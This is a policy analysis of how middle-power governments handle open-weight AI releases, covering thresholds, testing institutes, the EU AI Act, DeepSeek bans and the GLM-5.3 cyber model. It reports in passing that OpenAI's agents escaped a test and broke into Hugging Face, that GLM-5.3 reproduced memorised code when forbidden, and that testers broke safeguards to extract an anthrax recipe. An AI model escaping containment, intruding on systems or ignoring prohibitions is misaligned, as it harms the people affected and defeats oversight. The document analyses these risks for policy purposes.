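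Supporting a national developer does not guarantee open models in the long run. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that developers will eventually abandon openness, however strong their ideological commitment to it, because frontier models cost billions and free copies make it hard to earn the money back. Alibaba and Meta have already kept some of their newer models closed, as Mistral did with its best model in 2024, when the company was much smaller than it is now. Cohere has promised to keep publishing its models, but it has not yet had one good enough that publishing it would mean giving up much revenue.

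Governments' own interests can change in the same way. South Korea is taking equity in its frontier project so that the public can share in the returns, which gives the state a shareholder's reason to prefer sales to free downloads. Bae and Ryu also describe the future model as a national strategic asset, which governments do not usually let other countries copy. Even the target of rivalling Chinese open models does not require South Korea's model to be open.

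A government that wants openness to last would do best to write it into the contract early. A developer that is still behind gives up little by agreeing to publish its weights, but it will ask for a great deal in return once it has caught up. South Korea planned to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose the companies around February, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026) of ZDNet Korea. Until it signs with the companies, the ministry can still require them to publish their weights as a condition of funding.

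## The limited capacity of states to restrict releases

South Korea can require the developers it funds, by contract, to publish their weights. Stopping a developer from publishing is much harder. A government needs a rule for which models it covers, staff and computing power to test them, legal power to delay or refuse a release, and a way to act against weights on foreign servers. Most middle powers lack several of these, so they may allow open releases partly because they could not restrict them.

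### Choosing which models to cover

A restriction has to exempt most models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. Legislators usually base the threshold for restriction on the amount of computation used in training, because the developer knows this figure before release. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

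Such thresholds can miss strong models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula (six times parameters times tokens) puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Both were among the best open-weight models of their time, and both are below half the EU's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because of their capabilities or number of users, but it needs evidence about them to do so.

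A government with frontier laboratories in its country can ask their engineers how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. Other governments mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. Even the UK's AISI receives no information about how companies train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

A capability threshold would avoid counting operations, but governments would have to agree on where to set it. Özcan and her co-authors found no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a developer that cleared an open release under its own internal framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

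### Testing models before release

AISI's testers use a custom algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of questions until its safeguards fail. In May 2026 they used it to get a recipe for anthrax from one system, and they took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Open-weight models take more work to test, because testers also have to find out what a model can do after someone removes its refusal training or fine-tunes it on dangerous material.

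Good tests also take a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that the most informative evaluations may be expensive, and that estimates of a model's cyber risk mean little without the computing budget behind them. A poorly funded institute is therefore likely to miss abilities that a richer one would find, and to pass models that it should have stopped.

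Skilled testers are scarce too. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Countries without a frontier laboratory have few people with that kind of experience and few ways to attract them.

Early access to models is the hardest thing for middle-power governments to get. Anthropic let AISI test its Mythos model in April 2026, and no other government body outside the United States had access. A Chinese developer has little reason to send an unreleased model to the Canadian or South Korean government. Anyone can test open weights once they are public, but by then a government can no longer stop the release.

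### The power to refuse

In June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. According to Hansard, the minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. The government had taken much the same position a year earlier. Asked about statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

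After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan has told companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control, but he has no legal power to stop them.

Voluntary testing still has some effect. According to Hansard, the government told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had fixed many vulnerabilities found by AISI before releasing their models. Testing works best for closed models, because a developer cannot correct weights that people have already downloaded.

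A new law would give most middle powers only partial control over the release of open-weight models. They can order a domestic company not to publish a model's weights, but the developers of the strongest open-weight models are in China.

### Weights on foreign servers

Once a foreign developer has published a model, a government can ask the hosting site to remove it, order internet providers to block the site, punish people who use the model, or refuse to buy products that contain it. Blocking a hosting site such as Hugging Face would cut the country's researchers off from all the other models there, and determined users could still get the banned model from mirrors and torrents.

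American experience suggests that only the last option is practical. Sharma (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a government cannot embargo weights as it can equipment, or remove them as it can radios, and that a true download ban may not be lawful in the United States. Every restriction Congress has enacted so far applies to the government's own purchases and systems. One gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models.

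Even removing physical equipment is slow. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American telecom networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished after six years. A ban on an open-weight model would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a radio mast but would struggle to find a renamed copy of Qwen on a company's server.

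Two other Lawfare articles bear on whether a ban could work. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls help only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For Chinese models, the obvious chokepoint is the developer before release, and only Beijing can exert control there. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty. This matters especially to middle powers because a ban would remove the models that many of them want as protection against dependence.

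*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright American ban because open models meet needs that closed ones do not, such as Hugging Face's need to analyse a break-in at the company. But Uren expects the frequent release of highly capable open weights to end soon, because the American and Chinese governments both have reasons to restrict them. Middle powers would then face restrictions they had no part in designing.

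### Costs at home, releases abroad

A country that restricts its own developers bears the cost at home, while its residents can still download a similar model from abroad. A simple formula shows when a restriction would be worthwhile for that country:

*N = H × (1 − a) − K*

where *N* is the net benefit, *H* the harm that the release would cause if nothing similar were available, *a* the chance that similar foreign weights are available anyway, and *K* the cost to domestic developers and users. Suppose that *H* is €100 million and *K* is €30 million. If there is a 90% chance that similar weights are available, the restriction loses the country €20 million. If the chance is 20%, the country gains €50 million. The restriction pays only if the chance is below 70%.

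Developers in middle powers usually publish models weaker than the best Chinese ones, so *a* is close to 1 for most of what they release. *a* is much lower for a leading American laboratory, whose best model may have no open equivalent for months. A government may also ignore any harm that occurs abroad, which lowers *H*. The same restriction can therefore be worth the money for the United States but not for Switzerland.

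Restricting the use of foreign models has a similar problem. Law-abiding companies would stop using them, but a criminal could still download them, and an attacker in another country would not be subject to the ban. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 had a similar effect in the EU. The licence for its image-reading models, released in September 2024, gives no rights to people or companies based there. Meta had earlier said it would withhold such models because European regulation was unpredictable. European companies lost the right to use the models, but copies were still easy to find.

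### What the institutes have

The table compares the main government bodies that test or oversee advanced models. The figures are from different years, and some are launch budgets or plans. A question mark means evidence is missing.

| Body | Staff | Funding | Power over releases | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None | Yes, if developers agree |
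| EU AI Office | Over 125 for all its work (2025) | ? | Can evaluate models, and the Commission can have them restricted | Developers must notify the Commission of the most powerful models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | ? | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None | ? |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 (2025) | ? | None | ? |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned (2024) | ? | None, but the science ministry can order companies to stop breaking the law | ? |
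| Singapore AI Safety Institute | ? | S$50 million for its host centre (2022) | None | ? |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | ? | 205 million rupees for all safety work in the IndiaAI Mission (2024) | None | ? |

The UK is far ahead in resources. It has £66 million (about $88 million) a year, compared with roughly $7 million a year for Canada and about $2.5 million in total for the safety part of India's programme. The AI Security Institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

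AISI also has political support. In July 2026 the government announced that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. But its greater prominence has raised questions about its role. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path. It keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, while calls for regulation grow. Companies might be less willing to share unreleased models with a regulator that could block releases, unless the law required them to.

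Only some of the EU AI Office's staff specialise in testing models, since the office also promotes AI research and adoption. But unlike AISI, it is backed by a law that obliges developers to cooperate.

### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no penalties and does not require anyone to get permission before publishing a model. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. Japan therefore depends on persuasion, which works better on companies in Japan than on those in China.

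South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is stricter. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not single out open-weight models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

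The Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is probably too high to cover any model from South Korea's national contest. Training a model at that scale would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, almost as much as the government had spent on the whole contest by September. The Act could cover the new frontier project, which has 10,000 chips, but for now the ministry's safety rule applies to models that the country's developers can barely afford to train.

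On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer that Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It set no measurable threshold and named no agency to test the models. Start-ups objected, and a minister soon said that the rule was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

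India's advisory shows that a government can announce a release restriction without any capacity to enforce it. This lack of capacity probably made the restriction harder to defend, since nobody could tell a start-up how to get permission or how long it would take. But the ministry dropped the restriction within two weeks, before trying to build that capacity, which suggests that it was not very committed to the idea.

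### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties if they publish the weights, information about the architecture and instructions for use. These developers do not have to keep detailed technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on their models. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

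The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Whether or not the weights are open, developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act is strict with open models at this level because, according to its preamble, measures to make a model comply may be harder to carry out after its developer has published the weights. The Commission therefore wants to know about powerful models before their release, and developers must notify it within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

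The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users, because these developers can hardly monitor misuse after release.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing these dates for general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

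Among the rules now in force in these middle powers, the EU's come closest to restricting releases, although they do not require developers to get a licence before publishing. A recall would work for a closed model, but for an open one it could only stop official distribution. Enforcement against foreign companies is also uncertain. Unless it hopes to sell something in Europe later, a Chinese company that only uploads free weights to Hugging Face can ignore a fine much more easily than one that has revenue to lose from selling API access in the EU.

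### Capacity, will or jurisdiction

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argued from history that rules should come with the state capacity to enforce them. He wrote that early British laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. On this view, AISI is the start of an inspectorate.

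Testing capacity explains little about which governments restrict releases. The UK has the best-funded institute but cannot stop a release, while the EU has given itself more power with fewer expert testers and only one well-known developer of large models. The American government stopped two models within hours in June 2026, though its testing centre was to receive only about $10 million that year. A peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The government did not need a large institute because it acted on a report by Amazon's researchers and had authority over an American company, though better tests might have led to a better decision.

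That order applied to closed models on a company's own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the US government could have ordered it to take them down, but could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded. Even a superpower's jurisdiction is therefore most useful before release. Middle powers have jurisdiction over their own developers and, in the EU's case, over companies that want to sell in its large market.

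Narayan emphasised this limit, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island", and presented the problem as a reason for international action. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he quoted a letter from AISI, which warned of evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants an agreement at the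 G20 in 2027.

Limited jurisdiction cannot explain every case, though, because some governments could have restricted releases at home and chose not to. The South Korean government has full authority over LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and all three published their weights in a contest it ran. France could have asked for stricter rules on Mistral but campaigned against binding duties in 2023. The British government had not introduced its promised AI bill by June 2026, when peers were still asking about it, and Breese reported that ministers had still not settled on the rules in October.

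For now, the best explanation for why middle powers do not try to stop Chinese releases is that they have no jurisdiction over them, while they seem to leave their own developers alone mostly because they do not want to restrict them. These two causes are hard to separate, because a government has less reason to restrict its own companies if foreign models remain available. A domestic release that was clearly more dangerous than anything else available would make them easier to tell apart. No middle power has faced this yet, and some governments that now leave releases alone might well intervene if they did. The capacity to test models mainly affects how good any restriction would be.

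### Sharing tests and regulating use

States could get around some of these limits by pooling their testing. Ten countries that each paid £5 million a year could fund an institute three-quarters the size of AISI. But a shared institute would still need developers to give it models early, and each government would still need its own legal power to act on the results.

A small state could also rely on other countries' evaluations. This costs almost nothing for an open-weight model, because a result from London applies to the same file in Singapore. However, AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the American government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. If so, other governments would lack American results for the models their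 citizens can obtain most easily.

Governments can regulate what people do with models without having to stop downloads. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, opposes a ban on Chinese open models under the slogan "regulate conduct, not code". Laws against fraud and hacking already apply whichever model a criminal uses, but they do little to deter an attacker whom the police cannot identify or reach. They also come too late for the rare misuse that could kill many people.

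Britain is adding measures that reduce the damage from attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers are also considering rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and are preparing for incidents in which AI agents escape human control. These defences help against attacks that use any model, including models released in countries that ignore British law, and they need much less foreign cooperation than release restrictions do.

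Governments could also regulate the companies that supply or host models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the latest policy fight as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring all models, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. A middle power could adopt the same rule, but a developer might skip a small market, as Meta skipped even the EU. Government purchasing is easier to control, since a ministry can require safety tests for any model it uses without a foreign developer's cooperation.

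Rules for hosting companies would work best for the largest models. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most of its users will rent servers or send requests to a company that hosts it. A government could require domestic hosts to screen requests, keep records and suspend users who plan attacks, which would restore some of the protections that a model loses when its weights become public. Foreign hosts would be harder to regulate, and people could avoid these rules by running smaller models at home.

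## Security and safety objections within these states

Most middle-power governments do not restrict open releases, but some of their officials, legislators and researchers object to them. Public debate often confuses two objections. One is about where a model comes from. For example, a Chinese developer's app may send users' data to China, and the model itself may be biased or have hidden behaviour. The other is about what people can do with a powerful model that anyone can download, regardless of who made it.

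The remedy depends on the objection. A ministry worried about data leaving the country can run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers or use a Mistral model. Neither step stops criminals from using a powerful free model. Hidden behaviour, like data leaving the country, is a concern about where a model comes from, but self-hosting doesn't remove it because it is in the weights.

Official documents sometimes raise both objections at once. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists poor security and censorship as risks to developers, consumers and American national security. The censorship comes from DeepSeek being Chinese, but poor security would be a problem in a model from any country.

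### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and several governments acted against it within weeks.

| Government | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | The digital ministry told public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek |
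| Australia | 4 February 2025 | The government ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems |
| Canada | February 2025 | The federal government restricted the app on its mobile devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers, and the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from 15 February to 28 April |
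| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content |
| Czechia | 9 July 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek's products in public administration |

Most of these measures apply only to public bodies, and the rest concern the app and its handling of personal data. South Korea's intelligence service complained that the app collected too much personal data, and Berlin's data protection commissioner said that DeepSeek sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. None of the measures stops a company in Milan or Seoul from downloading DeepSeek's weights. The Australian order covers "products" in general, so a cautious department might also apply it to a downloaded model. It does not bind anyone outside government.

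The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, exempted open-source models from its warning about DeepSeek if they run locally, have no contact with the company's servers and are open to inspection. India also distinguished in practice between DeepSeek's own service and locally hosted models. On 29 January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

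A government can therefore ban DeepSeek's app and support open weights without contradicting itself. The Czech agency and the Indian minister saw downloading the model as the solution to the problem with the app.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 is the best test of the second objection so far. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai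 Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier. All the improvement came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Z.ai says on its page *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model in this area by having it practise cyber tasks, so only the speed can have been unexpected. Regulators who judge a model by the size of its pretraining run could easily miss such a change.

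### What the tests found

Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3, in different ways.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 points of 16 | – |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 points of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22 |
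| Irregular | Simulated attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
| Anthropic | Working attacks, share of attempts | 12% | Mythos: 14% |

According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 but is worse at exploiting them. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

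CAISI, the American testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found that the model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the public Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its results from the ExploitBench benchmark on 30 October. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on known flaws in one component of web browsers. The model submits code to an automatic scorer, which runs it and awards up to 16 points for what the code achieves. In a 2 October note on its tests of GLM-5.2, the institute had concluded that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

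In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 scored 2.80. Staff found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scorer on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the software connecting the model to the test handled the model's reasoning. After the change, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the Japanese test (2026) gives the same score for Opus 4.8 as the institute's note of 2 October, so the institute apparently did not rerun Opus with the new settings.

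If the institute had accepted its first result, it would have told the Japanese government that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The corrected run cost an estimated $679 in model fees and took about 74 hours. A small institute can therefore afford the test, but it needs staff who can recognise when the test isn't working properly.

The institute also lists limits. It tested the browser component alone, without a real browser's other protections. The flaws were already public, so the model may have learned the solutions in training. The scores do not show exactly which weakness each program used. But a low score does not prove a model lacks an ability, since attackers can give an open-weight model whatever tools and information they like.

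Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attack scenarios, which drew on real incidents and required the model to plan several dependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In separate tests on open-source code with planted flaws, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers forbade it.

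Benchmarks of this kind may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find new flaws. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers often use known flaws that their victims haven't fixed, and memorised knowledge helps with those.

Anthropic's staff published their own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous, but its finding about safeguards is still believable because Irregular, which has no such interest, met no refusals.

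The results are mostly consistent when the comparison models are ordered by release date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before August. If Anthropic's staff used that version, 12% against 14% is about what CAISI's estimate would predict. The gaps are larger for Mythos 5, which came out in June, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI is six to seven months, longer than CAISI's, but no tester found that GLM-5.3 matched the newest closed models on the harder work.

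### Safeguards that last after release

Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3, including training the model to refuse malicious tasks and running systems that screen risky requests and monitor its work. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

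Researchers are working on protections inside the weights, three of which Özcan and colleagues describe. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive further training, parameter-level encryption would let only people with a key modify the model, and machine unlearning is meant to delete dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. All three are at an early stage. In December 2024 a Princeton-led team re-examined two tamper-resistant methods and found that small changes in how an attacker retrained the model could defeat them. It is also uncertain whether unlearned knowledge stays deleted.

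A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and the protection withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier methods could. But the models could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

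Filtering training data is likely to help less with hacking. A developer can leave out papers about a few pathogens without making the model much less useful, but a model that understands software well enough to repair it has most of the knowledge required to attack it. Z.ai could have left out the special cyber training, though its model would still have had general coding skill.

### Who objects and what they ask for

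The security institutes mostly ask for preparation. AISI wrote in July 2026 that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

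Japan's institute suggests using its results to help companies decide which flaws to fix first. Companies have more flaws than their staff can fix, so they rank them by technical severity and by evidence that attackers already use them. The institute proposes also considering which flaws an open-weight model has learned to exploit, but it has not tested whether this would improve the ranking. It mentions reported cases of attackers running open-weight models on cloud servers they had broken into, but does not ask the government to restrict the models.

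In February 2024 the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models a credible security risk, though it thought a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to find ways of tracking models after release and to review whether developers could safely publish the weights of some types of model.

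The strongest objections come from academics. Two of the best-known critics work in Canada, whose government promotes open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto has compared publishing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal accepts that open release has been good for science so far, but argues that elected governments rather than company executives should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by experts from some 30 countries. In the UK, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that developers of highly capable models should consider alternatives to open release, such as releasing them in stages or only to vetted researchers.

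In France, Germany, South Korea and India, officials' public objections are mostly about where models come from or how to use them safely. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, publish guidance on deploying generative AI, covering risks such as tampered models and leaked data. In early 2025 the BSI called DeepSeek's app questionable for security-critical work. Neither agency asked in these statements for limits on what French or German developers may publish.

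### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and her colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the most developed alternative to either publishing a model's weights or keeping them private. They propose that developers release a model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows.

Safety institutes would first work with experts in fields such as biosecurity to define specific threats, the tests for them and the results that count as too dangerous. One possible format is AISI's "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety and supports it with evidence and argument. The test results would then determine how the developer could release the model. Most models would stay free to download. A model above a threshold but with clear scientific value could go only to researchers who had passed checks on their identity and purpose, as with the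 medical records in UK Biobank. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with the model but cannot copy its weights. Özcan and her colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, but they do not ask developers to withdraw existing models.

Parts of this already happen voluntarily. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025, and first trained the model to perform malicious tasks as a test. According to an article by the same researchers in Transformer, OpenAI released the model after finding it not "substantially" more dangerous than other available models, open or closed. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. The test was sensible because it measured the model as an attacker would use it. But comparing each release with what is already available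 lets the acceptable level of danger rise with every new model.

Restricting downloads to approved researchers has also failed to keep weights private. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. One leak has the same effect as an open release. Sandboxes are safer because users never receive the weights, but they do not help a ministry that wants a model nobody can withdraw. Stricter access tiers therefore protect better against misuse but leave governments more dependent on the provider.

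Z.ai's delay was a small version of staged release. It gave defenders two weeks on top of a lag of about four months, or roughly 11% more time. That isn't much for organisations that are slow to fix flaws. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that companies took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Anthropic's and Irregular's tests showed that the delay also did not make the safeguards last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) compares Z.ai's temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

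A delay would be more useful if the developer published the weights only after the model passed a test or defenders fixed the flaws the model had found. Z.ai instead announced the approximate length of its delay before finishing its security checks.

### The replies

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the same tools as attackers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheap way for companies to search their own systems for flaws. Z.ai released a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit.

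Anthropic's programme shows that defenders can have such tools without an open release. The selected organisations that used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the company and the US government choose who takes part. When Mythos 5 became available again after the American order of June 2026, it went first to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A hospital in Lyon or Osaka could not count on being chosen, so the argument that open release helps defenders is stronger in middle powers than in the United States. However, that argument assumes that defenders can repair flaws about as fast as attackers can exploit them, and Verizon's figures suggest that many cannot.

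Another reply is that closed models fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own. These incidents justify testing closed models just as strictly, but they don't make the risks equal. Anthropic could correct the fault in Fable 5's safeguards for every user, which Z.ai cannot do for GLM-5.3.

Some people doubt that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. Attackers presumably can too, but free models let them search more software with less skill. Özcan and her colleagues concede that there has been no widespread catastrophic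 misuse of open-weight models so far, but argue that waiting for it before acting could be a serious mistake.

For a middle power, the strongest reply to these objections is that restricting models at home does not stop releases abroad. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. This argument is hard to answer when a British or Korean developer's model is weaker than GLM-5.3. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because although attackers may eventually get equivalent abilities, a delay of a few months still gives defenders time to fix flaws, which is how AISI and Anthropic want to use the lag.

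### Whether the objections have changed policy

Objections to a model's country of origin have changed policy quickly. Italy acted within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. Its regulator already had the legal power, the measure cost Italian companies very little, and the authorities could enforce it through app stores and office computers.

Objections about what the models can do have had much less effect on policy. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose exemption for open models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. Elsewhere, governments have responded with more testing, warnings and stronger defences. None of the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada is known to have stopped or delayed a domestic release of model weights because of what the model could do. The clearest concession to these worries in 2026 was the delay by Z.ai, a Chinese company.

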